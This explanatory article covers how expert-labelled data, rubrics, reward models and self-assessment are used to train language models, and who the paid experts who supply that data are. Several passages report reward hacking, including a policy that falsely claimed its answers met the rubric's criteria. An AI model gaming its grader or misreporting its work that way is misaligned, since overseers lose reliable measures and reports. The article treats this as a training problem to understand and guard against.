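# Expert-labelled evaluation data and model self-assessment in the training of language models

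## What is expert-labelled evaluation data, and how does a model learn from it?

Expert-labelled evaluation data consists of tasks, reference answers, comparisons, grades and marking criteria produced by people qualified in the relevant field. For example, a lawyer might write a question about a merger and list the points that a sound answer must contain. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use this data to test finished models and train new ones. During training, a language model now often marks answers in place of the expert. Sometimes the model being trained marks its own answers, which is called self-assessment.

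A question can have many good answers, all of which have to meet the same few conditions. *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a user who wants somewhere to eat in New York on Tuesday with a vegan friend.

### How a language model learns

In pre-training, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. It gains a great deal of knowledge this way, but it does not acquire the habit of answering questions. Given the dinner question, it may add three more questions, because questions on web forums often come in batches. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example. Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that had only been pre-trained, continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with the right name, then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order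 and facts about the 2009 calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model that had also gone through post-training, gave the name and the dates of the presidency and stopped.

Post-training is all training after pre-training, and it usually begins with imitation. People or stronger models write example answers, and the model is trained to predict them piece by piece, as it did with web text. An example answer to the dinner question might name a restaurant, confirm that it opens on Tuesdays and mention two vegan dishes. Imitation teaches the model what an answer looks like. But it treats the example as the only text to reproduce, so it can't teach the model that another restaurant would have done just as well, or that recommending a steakhouse is a worse mistake than writing a clumsy sentence.

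In reinforcement learning (RL), the model learns from scores on its own answers instead of copying text. The model, called the policy at this stage, produces several answers to a question. A grader gives each answer a score, called the reward, and an update to the model's internal numbers makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Suppose four answers to the dinner question score 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. A common update rule compares each score with the group average, which is 0.5. The update then makes the first answer more likely and the last less likely, while the middle two have no effect. Training repeats this over a large set of questions, usually for thousands of steps.

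Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, write the goal as maximising J(π) = E[R(x, y)]. Here x is a question, y is an answer from the policy π, R is a reward between 0 and 1, and E is the average over questions and answers. Developers often add a penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point, but only R measures the quality of an answer, so if R scores dinner suggestions wrongly, nothing else in the formula corrects the error.

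Post-training methods have drawn the reward, R, from different sources. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that ChatGPT made famous, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns from their choices to predict which answers people will prefer. That model's output is the reward. A newer source is the verifiable reward, which a fixed check computes, for example by comparing the final number in a maths answer with the known solution or by running a piece of code against its tests. Neither source helps much when recognising a good answer takes professional knowledge and no program can do it, so developers turn to experts for those tasks.

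### What an expert can supply

An expert's label can take five forms, which differ a good deal in what they convey.

| Form of label | Applied to the dinner question | Information in it |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | A full reply that names a suitable restaurant | One complete solution |
| Comparison | Reply A is better than reply B | Which answer wins, without the margin or the reason |
| Grade | 4 out of 5 | A level of quality |
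| Written critique | "This restaurant closes on Tuesdays" | Where the answer fails, and often how to mend it |
| Rubric | Open on Tuesday night; has vegan options; in New York City | Conditions that any good answer has to meet |

Reference answers take a long time to write because the expert has to do the whole task. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks based on the work of 44 occupations. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average, and a few take weeks. For the 220 tasks that OpenAI published, other experts ranked finished pieces of work without knowing who or what had produced them, and each comparison took over an hour on average. This fits Lambert's remark that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. Still, an hour is a long time for a specialist to spend on a comparison,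 which Song and colleagues count as a single bit of information. Lambert also points out that both answers may be wrong, in which case the expert has only picked the less wrong one.

A grade seems to carry more information than a comparison, and an expert can give one after reading a single answer, but people use scales differently. *The science of rubric design* (2025), a guide from Snorkel AI, a company that sells data for AI development, notes that raters tend to avoid the ends of the scale and that some mark everything high or everything low. One physician may give a 4 to an answer that another would give a 3. Comparisons avoid this problem because a strict rater and a lenient one can still agree on which of two answers is better. Lambert reports that developers commonly train on rankings and keep ratings as supplementary information.

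A written critique gives more information than a score but less than a full solution. It can locate an error, name a requirement the answer failed to meet or suggest a repair, and Song and colleagues argue that it costs less than a complete demonstration. The experts in GDPval justified their rankings in writing, apparently within the same hour or so, which suggests that writing a critique takes little extra time once the expert has read the work. RL needs a numerical reward, however, so Song and colleagues let the policy answer, read a critique and try again, then train it to give the improved answer at the first attempt. This method outperformed ordinary RL on puzzles, competition mathematics and creative writing. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) instead uses written feedback to improve the model that assigns the reward. The paper predicts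 that expert supervision will become steadily more expensive as models' answers grow more complex. However, its experiments used a language model in place of the expert, so the results do not show how many human hours the method would save.

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for marking an answer. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) requires a rubric to have an explicit structure, criteria that are in plain language and independent of one another, and wording that lets different graders reach the same verdict. In the most finely divided rubrics, each criterion is a statement that is either true or false of the answer.

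*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for law and finance, includes the criterion "The response discusses IRC Section 355", which carries a negative weight. Section 355 is a provision of the US tax code on corporate spin-offs, and it had no bearing on the question. A specialist knows that the citation is out of place, though a lay reader could easily take it for a sign of learning. The criterion puts the specialist's knowledge into a form that anyone, or any program that can read, can apply. Weights in PRBench range from −10, for an error that ruins the answer, to +10, for an essential point.

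Rubrics are slow to write. Wang and colleagues, whose benchmark covers chemistry, physics, finance and consulting, report that each task took 10 to 20 hours of expert work, which included devising the question, writing about 15 to 60 criteria and marking three models' answers against all of them. Reviewers sent back 41.4% of the criteria for improvement at some stage. Snorkel AI quotes the developers of PaperBench, a test of whether AI systems can replicate machine-learning papers, as saying that each paper's rubric took several weeks. But a finished rubric can mark any number of new answers without further work from the expert, whereas a comparison applies only to the two answers compared. In RL, this matters more than the time spent writing the rubric, because the model produces new answers at every step.

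### The same data as a test and as a reward

A question with a rubric can be used to test a model without changing it. The model answers, and a grader marks the answer against the rubric. Akyürek and colleagues tested 20 models this way, and the best scored about half of the available marks. The same question and rubric can also be used for training, where the score serves as a reward that is used to update the model. At AI Engineer, a conference for developers, Will Brown of the company Prime Intellect called training environments and evaluations "really the same thing", since both consist of tasks, a harness that runs the model on them, and rewards.

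A reward has the same ingredients as a test, but it has to be much more robust, because RL in effect searches for answers that score well, including bad ones that the grader wrongly scores highly. For example, a grader might accept "open on Tuesday night" whenever the reply asserts it, whether or not it is true. In a test, perhaps two replies in a hundred make the assertion falsely, so the score is slightly too high and the ranking of models hardly changes. In training, those two replies get full marks, and the update makes similar replies more common in the next batch. Asserting an opening time is easier than getting it right, so false assertions can spread until they dominate.

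Researchers call this reward hacking, meaning that the reward rises while the quality it stands for does not. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports a case much like the imagined one, in which a policy claimed more and more often that its answers satisfied the rubric, although they lacked the required derivation. Lambert traces the general pattern to Goodhart's law, in its popular form "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Epoch AI, a research organisation, interviewed people about RL training tasks, and they consistently named resistance to reward hacking as a key criterion of quality.

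A reward also has to score some of the policy's answers higher than others. If all four dinner suggestions receive the same score, each equals the group average and the update is zero, as Song and colleagues show for rules of this kind. A developer can still learn something about the model from a test that every answer fails, but the policy learns nothing when that test is its reward. Training also requires a large volume of grades, and Snorkel AI considers it impractical to have people grade inside a training loop with thousands of steps.

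The same question should not be used both to train and to evaluate a model, because a high mark may then reflect the training and no wider skill. Wang and colleagues therefore keep half of their tasks private, and Akyürek and colleagues hold back a separate set to detect models that have already been exposed to the published questions.

### Who or what gives the grade

Some answers can be marked without judgement by a fixed check, a small program that always returns the same verdict on the same answer. Wang and colleagues list the usual uses: competition problems with a unique answer, code that has to pass tests, and instructions such as using a certain word five times. In its documentation, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, recommends grading by code as the fastest and most reliable method. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats the verifiable reward as the simplest rubric, with a single criterion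 that a program can decide.

Most professional work has only a few parts that a program can check, and so does the dinner question. A program could compare the restaurant's listed hours with the date, as long as the reply gives the restaurant's name in a form the program can extract. It could hardly judge whether the reply explains the menu well enough to reassure a vegan. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) divides its rubric criteria in this way. Code checks every criterion that has a known target, such as an option letter or a time, and a language model handles the "fuzzy" ones, which require understanding the text.

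A person is the obvious grader for those fuzzy criteria, and Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts for their own benchmark. Training usually involves too many answers for people to grade, so a model grader does it instead. This is a language model that marks answers; papers also call it a judge or a verifier. In the setup that *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, the grader reads the answer and decides whether each criterion holds, and a formula combines the verdicts and weights into one reward. The expert's judgement therefore reaches the policy only through written criteria and the grader's reading of them, and errors can enter at either step. The reward model in RLHF is similar, but it learns from comparisons and works without written criteria.

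A model grader can be larger than the policy, come from another company or have special training for the task. In self-assessment, the policy or a copy of it marks the policy's own answers. Snorkel AI mentions that developers already do this. The argument for self-assessment is that checking an answer can be easier than producing one. Wang and colleagues give the example of Sudoku, where a hard grid can take an expert a long time to solve but anyone who knows the rules can verify a completed one. If the same holds for a language model on a given task, its marks may be better than its answers, and training on the marks can improve the answers.

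The argument against using a copy of the policy as its grader is that the two share their errors. If the policy has learned the wrong closing day for a restaurant, it will recommend going on a day when the restaurant is closed, and the copy, which has the same weights and so the same mistake, will probably approve the recommendation. A separate grader may have learned the correct day, and the chance of this depends on how different it is from the policy. Wang and colleagues note that language models tend to overrate answers from their own model family as well as their own, so a grader from the same family as the policy may be less independent than it looks.

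## How has the human labeller's job changed?

In 2022, OpenAI's labellers wrote sample answers to everyday requests and ranked the model's attempts. By 2026, a labeller was often a banker, lawyer or scientist who wrote a difficult task and a list of criteria for grading it. A model then applied the criteria to answers that no person read. Each change shifted some of the judging from people to machines. Developers kept using the older methods, so all four kinds of work in this table still exist.

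| Source of the reward | What people produce | What the machine took over |
|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons | Sample answers and rankings | Scoring new answers |
| AI comparisons | Instructions for the labelling model, and checks on the result | Choosing the better of two answers |
| Fixed checks | Problems with a known answer or a set of tests | All of the marking |
| Rubrics | Hard tasks, reference answers and weighted criteria | Applying the criteria |

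### Writing and ranking answers

InstructGPT was OpenAI's attempt to make its earlier model GPT-3 follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the company hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data company. OpenAI screened applicants on how well they handled sensitive prompts and how often they agreed with its researchers. Most of the prompts the contractors worked on came from OpenAI's customers. Typical ones asked for a story about a bear who befriends a seal, or for ideas to regain enthusiasm for a career. A careful reader can judge such answers without special training. OpenAI generally told the contractors to skip tasks that required expertise they lacked.

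OpenAI's contractors first wrote sample answers, and the company trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. For about 33,000 prompts, the contractors also ranked between four and nine of the model's answers from best to worst. This saves time because one ranking of nine answers provides 36 pairwise comparisons.

The pairs train the reward model, a language model with a new final layer that outputs one number instead of text. For each pair, training goes through four steps:

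1. The reward model reads the prompt with answer A and gives it a score, r_A. It then does the same for answer B, which gets r_B.
2. A formula turns the gap between the scores into a probability that a labeller prefers A: P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 1 in A's favour gives about 73%.
3. The loss, a measure of error, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeller's actual choice. It is close to zero if the model was confident and right, and large if the model was confident and wrong.
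4. An update to the model's internal numbers reduces the loss by raising the chosen answer's score relative to the other's.

Suppose the reward model gives 1 to a restaurant with a vegan menu and 0 to a steakhouse. If the labeller chose the first restaurant, the loss is 0.31 and the correction is small. If the model had reversed the scores, the loss would be 1.31 and the correction much larger. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so a single score has no meaning on its own. OpenAI shifted all the scores so that the contractors' own sample answers averaged zero.

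Once the reward model existed, training no longer required contractors to read the answers. OpenAI ran RL on another 31,000 prompts that had no human labels, and the reward model scored every answer. Contractors then preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Between models of equal size, they preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time.

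Two contractors who compared the same answers agreed about 73% of the time. The reward model correctly predicted the choices of contractors whose labels it was trained on 72% of the time, and those of other contractors 70% of the time. It could therefore replace a contractor about as well as another contractor could, and it seems to have learned their habits too. When asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could predict it accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that such hedging arose partly because they had told the contractors to reward humility, and the reward model learned this preference from their labels.

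### Letting a model make the comparisons

The reward model removed people from the RL loop, but developers still had to pay for the human comparisons used to train it. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) tested whether a language model could supply those comparisons instead. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Anthropic had introduced the approach in 2022 with Constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers against written principles.

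In the Google team's version, a large model called PaLM 2 read a Reddit post and two summaries of it, explained which was better, and then output "1" or "2". The researchers recorded the probability of each output, so a label might be 0.6 to 0.4. This showed how strongly the model preferred one summary, which a person's simple choice does not. The order of the summaries affected the verdict, especially with smaller models, so the team had the model judge each pair twice, once in each order, and averaged the results. They then trained a reward model on these labels, much as InstructGPT's had been trained on labels from people.

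Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label costs $0.06 and a human label $0.67. They based the human figure on about 300 words of reading at Google Cloud's rate for simple classification, and left out the cost of training annotators or hiring experts. They based the AI figure on OpenAI's GPT-4 prices, although PaLM 2 did the labelling in the experiments. Neither number is exact, but the gap would be far wider for a specialist who needs an hour per comparison.

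The cheaper AI labels worked about as well as human labels. Human evaluators preferred summaries from the model trained on AI labels to those from a model trained by imitation alone 71% of the time, compared with 73% for the model trained on human labels. When evaluators compared summaries from the AI-label and human-label models directly, they preferred each about equally often. Both models had learned to write longer summaries, which people tend to like. Correcting for length reduced the figures to 59% and 61%, so length explained part of the improvement, but the two methods still performed about equally. They were also close on helpful conversation, but the model trained on AI labels was better at avoiding harmful replies, with 88% of its answers harmless, compared with 76% for the model trained on human labels.

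Reward models trained on AI labels predicted people's choices less accurately than those trained on human labels (74% against 79% on summaries, and 68% against 76% on helpful conversation), but the policies trained with them were no worse. Lee and colleagues conclude that accuracy on held-out comparisons is an imperfect guide to how useful a reward model will be, and that the reliable test is to train a policy and have people evaluate it. People still did that evaluation in this study, with three raters assessing each of about 2,000 sets of answers.

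The team also tried a form of self-assessment. For helpful conversation, a copy of the policy from before RL rated each new answer from 1 to 10, and that rating was used as the reward, without a separate reward model. Evaluators preferred the trained model to the starting model 66% of the time.

These experiments covered only Reddit posts and general conversation. They are good evidence that a model's comparisons can replace a generalist's on work that a generalist can judge, but they did not test whether a model can compare two merger opinions or two diagnoses.

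### Answers that a program can check

Human and AI comparisons both train the policy on judgements of answers, so it can learn to produce answers that are preferred but wrong. In mathematics and programming, developers could avoid relying on such judgements. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a model called R1-Zero that learned to reason without imitating human-written solutions. It received a verifiable reward for a correct final answer or working code, and an equally weighted format reward for putting its reasoning between designated markers.

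R1-Zero's training run needed grades for about 5.3 million answers (16 answers to each question, 32 questions per step and 10,400 steps). OpenAI's experts spent an hour or more on each comparison for GDPval, and at that pace, grading the answers by hand would take over five million hours. Grading them with a program took almost no time by comparison. Training on those grades raised the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school pupils, from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human entrant's score.

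DeepSeek says it did not use a learned reward model for R1-Zero because its researchers had seen policies hack such models during large RL runs, and because retraining the reward model to keep up takes a lot of computing power. They also suspected that human solutions might hold the policy back by confining it to human ways of reasoning. People contributed to R1-Zero's reward only before training began, by setting problems whose answers a program could check.

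R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, was hard to read, and did poorly at writing and open-ended questions, which its training did not reward. To build the finished R1, DeepSeek again used subjective judgments. It added thousands of examples in a conversational style and a reward model for helpfulness, trained on 66,000 comparisons. DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model, made those comparisons, judging each pair four times with the answers in random order, and DeepSeek kept only the pairs with a clear winner. V3 and R1 started from the same pre-trained model, so this is close to self-assessment. DeepSeek trained another reward model on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled "safe" or "unsafe".

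DeepSeek trusted preference-based rewards less than its fixed checks. It used these rewards in only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final RL stage, because using them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

R1's reward came from several sources at once, which is typical. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, list other sources, including the policy's certainty in its own answer, agreement among several of its answers, and visible events such as the outcome of a game. Certainty and agreement come from the policy itself, as self-assessment does, and need no labels. But Yang and colleagues warn that a reward is more exposed to correlated errors and exploitation when it rests on less independent evidence.

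### Has training moved from pre-training to reinforcement learning?

The success of R1 and similar models led many people to say that AI training had shifted from pre-training to RL. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, OpenAI increased the amount of pre-training about a million-fold between GPT-1 and GPT-4, but developers have scaled it up little since then and have focused on large amounts of RL. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, describe laboratories as "laser focused" on computing power for RL, though they add that pre-training continues to improve.

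Published figures show that RL's share of the computing has grown from almost nothing. InstructGPT's largest RL run took 60 petaflop/s-days (each is a day of computing at a thousand trillion operations per second), less than 2% of the 3,640 used to pre-train GPT-3. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) breaks down the computing used for a recent set of models, some of which reason at length before they answer. RL took about 1.4 million GPU hours (hours of work by a single AI chip), or 17% of the total, not counting the computing used to generate training data in advance.

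These two shares are not quite comparable, because one is a share of operations and the other a share of hours. RL spends much of its time generating answers, which uses chips less efficiently than pre-training does. Epoch AI assumes in its cost estimates that pre-training achieves 15% to 35% of a chip's peak speed and RL only 5% to 20%. If RL ran at half the efficiency of everything else, 17% of the hours would be about 9% of the operations, but a developer who pays by the hour would still pay for the full 17%.

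One case does point to a reversal. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a business blog post, reports that Cursor, the maker of a coding tool, used more computing power on RL for its model Composer 1.5 than had gone into pre-training the base model. The post concludes that the same now holds at the leading laboratories in general, but a single coding model is far too little evidence for that. Cursor applied twenty times as much RL as before to the same pre-trained base. A company that keeps reusing a base can add RL indefinitely without repeating pre-training, whereas a laboratory that builds a new base has to do both.

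Research on how best to split a fixed budget also gives most of it to pre-training. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports experiments on small models in which the best share for RL rose from about 20% at 50 million parameters to about 28% at 680 million. That trend favours RL as budgets grow, but it may not hold at the scale of commercial models, because the largest model tested is about 600 times smaller than Llama 3.1 405B. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), a theoretical paper, also gives pre-training the largest share. In its calculations, the best share for RL rises with the budget and then falls.

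Laboratories still pre-train models. In "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed its next pre-training run, which implies that it still plans one. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* describes the data on scaling RL as thin, and any precise figure for RL's share of training in the leading commercial models would be a guess. It seems that much of the recent growth in training has gone into RL, while pre-training remains the larger expense wherever a full breakdown exists.

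For labellers, the growth matters more than the exact share because it increases the number of answers that need grading. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* also predicts that those answers will get longer as models reason more and carry out multi-stage tasks. Both trends favour recording human judgement in a form that a machine can reuse.

### Specialists write the criteria

Fixed checks are reusable in this sense, but few kinds of work allow them. 凤凰网's Chinese-language feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) draws on interviews with more than 30 data workers. It describes an industry worry that progress would stall because chatbots trained on people's ratings had become good at sounding clever but remained unreliable. Software was the exception, since a model could run its code and learn from the result. No such test exists for a financial analysis or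 an advertisement. AI companies set out to create one, and have paid billions of dollars to professionals who can write down what makes work in their field good.

Chen and colleagues give a similar account of the research. Verifiable rewards worked so well in mathematics and code that it became obvious open-ended tasks had nothing comparable. Researchers began to train models with rubrics, which they had mainly used to evaluate finished models.

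Generalists could seldom write a good rubric in law or medicine, and many answers had become too technical for them to compare. In 2022, OpenAI advised contractors to skip every question that required expertise, but a contractor who does so can't help once those are the questions the developer cares about. Even specialists have limits. Yang and colleagues note that when a task approaches expert difficulty, the evaluator may need a model's help to find the errors.

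The new work is more varied than ranking. Besides rubrics and ideal answers, the workers in the 凤凰网 feature write "reasoning traces", which explain each step towards the ideal answer in the style of a chatbot thinking aloud. Others review their colleagues' rubrics. Many have to write "stumpers", requests that the current model fails. A model learns nothing from tasks it always gets right, so labellers have to keep finding harder ones. One worker tried to stump the models with a dashboard for managing stock and found this much harder than it sounds.

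The largest projects simulate a whole workplace. Teams of lawyers, bankers or consultants receive email accounts and calendars and act out a business scenario, such as a fictional mining company deciding whether to enter the data-centre business, producing a hundred or more documents in the process. A second team then uses the documents to set tasks that the model can't complete, and writes rubrics and ideal answers for those tasks.

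Yang and colleagues sort these changes into five levels according to how much people still have to do during training. At the lowest level, people judge every answer. At the second, they supply a standard that a machine can apply repeatedly, such as InstructGPT's reward model or an expert's rubric. The third level uses rewards that need no human evaluation, the fourth uses tasks that models generate for themselves, and the fifth is an idealised loop in which the policy, its rewards and its tasks all develop together. The levels do not measure how good or reliable the resulting model is, and a developer can have sound reasons to stay at a lower one.

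The clearest evidence that specialists displaced generalists comes from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which calls its annotators "AI tutors". In September 2025 it dismissed at least 500 people from its data annotation team, its largest team, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk's xAI Lays Off Hundreds of Data Annotators*, which relays reporting by Business Insider. Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* (2025) quotes the email to staff: "we no longer need most generalist AI tutor positions". The same month, xAI announced that it would expand its team of specialist tutors tenfold, in fields such as finance and medicine.

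The expansion did not go smoothly. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026) reported in June that the company had stopped recruiting specialists after months of seeking accountants, scientists and comedians, and suggested that xAI might be changing how it develops its models. Bhowmik (2026), in *Elon Musk’s xAI Reportedly Pauses Hiring For Grok ‘AI Tutors’*, cites Bloomberg's sources as saying that the personnel department had more applicants than it could process and that the pause was probably temporary. A week later, Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026) still counted hundreds of experts on the team. The specialists had evidently not been cut as the generalists had, though that figure does not show whether the team ever grew tenfold.

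xAI is also unusual in employing so many tutors itself, where its rivals rely mostly on contractors from outside firms, so its staffing may not match theirs. Generalist work certainly continues elsewhere. One of the workers in the 凤凰网 feature assessed whether a chatbot had followed instructions and used a suitable tone with people who seemed to be practising their English. Another, a former online tutor, played recorded conversations at a tenth of their normal speed and marked, to the millisecond, when each speaker started and stopped.

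## Who are the experts, and who supplies them?

Most of the specialists who write tasks and rubrics are freelancers. Some used to work for Goldman Sachs or McKinsey, and some do the labelling alongside a regular job, according to Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025). Others took it up because they could not find work in their own field. AI developers seldom hire specialists directly and instead buy the work from data companies. These companies maintain expert networks, which are pools of vetted specialists who can start when an order comes in.

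What counts as expertise depends on what the customer wants. Labelbox's *An economic report on the human expertise fueling frontier AI* (2025) lists scientists with doctorates, medallists from mathematics Olympiads and experienced clinicians. In a feature that Longreads excerpted and 凤凰网 ran in Chinese, the journalist Josh Dzieza describes job advertisements for chefs, police sergeants, rental-counter clerks and experts in the humour of North American teenagers. Familiarity with local humour can affect the quality of labels. Contrary Research, which profiles private companies for investors, reports that in 2022 the data company Surge AI rechecked a Google dataset that sorted Reddit posts by emotion, and judged 30% of the labels severely wrong. Workers in India had labelled the sarcastic comment "Yay, cold McDonald's. My favorite" as love. Surge sells a more expensive alternative to such labelling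 and so had an interest in finding errors, but this example is hard to dispute.

Labelbox calls its expert network Alignerr, after "aligning" a model, which means bringing its behaviour into line with what people want. Alignerr describes its members as professionals who align models by creating specialised data. The similarly named *Aligner* (Ji and colleagues, 2024) is a neural network that corrects another model's answers.

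### How developers find experts

Some data companies are essentially marketplaces that recruit and vet individuals, then match them with a developer's project. Mercor, the best known, began in 2023 by matching software engineers in India with American start-ups. AI developers kept asking it for professionals who could produce training data, so it changed its business. Applicants spend 20 minutes on video with an AI interviewer, which draws on their CVs and asks follow-up questions. According to Contrary Research's profile of Mercor, they may retake the interview up to three times and a pass counts for later projects, so a physician tested on diagnostic reasoning does not have to qualify again. Those who pass compare answers, write reference answers and rubrics, or build simulated workplaces for models to practise in.

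The same profile reports that by October 2025 Mercor had more than 30,000 active experts in over 45 countries. It paid them $85 an hour on average and more than $1.5 million a day in total. That works out to about 17,600 paid hours a day, or roughly four hours a week for each expert, so few of them can have been working full time. Mercor makes money by charging developers more than it pays the experts. The mark-up was reportedly about 35% in February 2024. At that rate, a developer would pay about $115 for an hour of work that earns the expert $85.

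Handshake has run a recruitment site for college students since 2014, and its network includes 18 million students and alumni. In 2025 it began matching educated English speakers from that network with post-training tasks, and it checks the results on its own annotation platform. Contrary Research puts the annualised revenue of this business at $1 billion in 2026, before deducting the experts' pay, and Mercor's at $2 billion.

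Other suppliers manage the labelling as well as the recruitment, so the developer receives finished data. Surge AI recruits through a subsidiary, DataAnnotation, which has more than a million workers, including generalists, in 50 countries. The workers compare answers, write rubrics and try to make models break their safety rules. Applicants take tests that imitate the job, and once they are working, Surge checks them with hidden quizzes, manual review and software that tracks their performance. Surge charges 1.5 to 10 times as much as its competitors, and in 2024 it had revenue of $1.2 billion with 250 staff of its own.

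Scale AI, founded in 2016, had revenue of $870 million in 2024. It recruits for language-model work through a platform called Outlier and claims more than 700,000 contributors with degrees. Its headcount isn't comparable with those of Surge and Mercor, because Scale's includes anyone who finished college, Surge's includes people without specialist training, and Mercor's covers only active contractors.

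Labelbox lets clients choose experts themselves or use a managed service. Clients of Labelbox's *Alignerr Connect* can look through candidates' assessment scores, interview transcripts and recent performance, and choose whom to take on. Labelbox's *Knowledge work rubrics for frontier RL* advertises a managed service in which an expert decides what matters in an answer and a Labelbox review team turns this into a consistent scorecard. The developer scores its model, finds the criteria on which it does badly, changes the data or the weights and scores it again. In the podcast *AI's Unsung Hero* (Sharma and Bornstein, 2025), Labelbox's chief executive, Manu Sharma, discusses how models now learn to assess their own answers as well as to give them. Labelbox built its expert network in response to these changes in training.

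Labelbox says that Alignerr admits the "top 3%" of data talent, at a lower acceptance rate than Harvard's. But an acceptance rate depends on who applies, and AI interviewers let companies invite almost anyone at little cost. One worker Dzieza interviewed applied for dozens of Mercor jobs and got three, which was not unusual. A low rate shows that a company has many applicants to choose from, but not how well it tells a good cardiologist from a mediocre one.

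A developer can also employ experts directly, as xAI does with its hundreds of AI tutors. The developer then instructs them itself rather than through a supplier.

A benchmark usually needs a much smaller panel. Mercor engaged about 100 experts for the first version of APEX, its test of work in investment banking, consulting, law and medicine, which it launched in October 2025. They produced 200 tasks, each of which would take a professional one to eight hours, and rubrics averaging 29 criteria, or about 5,800 criteria in total and 58 per expert. OpenAI also assembled a panel for GDPval. Benchmark designers can use the marketplaces too. AITraining.jobs' *Geophysics Expert* reproduces a Mercor advertisement from December 2026 for someone to design and review tests of mineral exploration, at $80 to $90 an hour.

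### Pay

HireArt, a recruitment company, compiled pay rates from more than 150 sources in 2025, and Briefly's *AI model training needs are changing, with subject experts pushing aside generalist* summarises the results. Built In, a site about technology careers, lists the pay that several platforms advertise. The Communications Workers of America (CWA), a union, surveyed data workers about what they earned.

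| Work | Pay per hour | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Entry-level generalists in the US, 2025 | $12.50–15.50 | HireArt, in Briefly |
| Leading medical experts, 2025 | $60 to over $180 | HireArt, in Briefly |
| DataAnnotation, generalists, August 2026 | $25–50 | Contrary Research |
| DataAnnotation, specialists in engineering, law, medicine and finance, August 2026 | $75–150 | Contrary Research |
| Outlier, generalists | Up to $15 | Built In |
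| Outlier, physics experts | $30–50 | Built In |
| Mercor, average, October 2025 | $85 | Contrary Research |
| Data workers surveyed by the union, median | $15 | CWA |

An advertised rate applies only while there is work. Two-thirds of the workers in the union's survey spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for that time. An expert who earns $85 an hour for ten hours and waits unpaid for another five averages about $57 an hour. The union argues on workers' behalf, and its median is probably more representative of generalists than of physicians. Scale AI, by contrast, describes the industry as a source of "flexible earning opportunities" for tens of thousands of people.

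Some experts are paid well. Dzieza interviewed a playwright who was making $10,000 a month. But professionals are not always given work that uses their expertise. In the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*, a journalist describes anonymising images and identifying Urdu and English for the supplier Invisible Technologies, which paid by the task.

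### From the interview to an accepted rubric

Dzieza's feature follows a writer it calls Katya through several Mercor projects. AI had automated much of the content marketing she had hoped to do for a living. She answered a LinkedIn advertisement for copywriting at $45 an hour or more, and an AI called Melvin interviewed her on camera. It seemed to have read her CV and asked specific questions about it. A few weeks later Mercor offered her a job. She had to sign a contract, pass a background check and install monitoring software on her computer. Contrary Research lists further steps for Mercor's recruits, including proof of identity and an agreement giving up their rights in the work.

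Katya then joined a Slack channel where hundreds of people were already working. For each task, she spent several hours writing a request that someone might make of a chatbot, the ideal reply, and a rubric, which is a detailed checklist of what made the reply ideal. Other contractors then reviewed the finished task. Reviewers often send criteria back for improvement, as they did for ProfBench. Once a rubric has passed review, other workers may use it to grade chatbots' answers or to write new ideal answers.

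On a later project, Katya's request also had to make the current model fail. Mercor allowed her the same time for this harder task and paid her $8 an hour less. Under a rule like this, an expert can write a flawless rubric and still have nothing to submit because the model succeeded. One linguist had been delivering three or four rubrics a week for a year. Then, in late 2025, the models began to find the right papers on any obscure theory or Indigenous language they were asked about, and the linguist's output fell to about one rubric a week. Everyone else's output on the project fell too, and the project closed.

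### Cancellations, monitoring and secrecy

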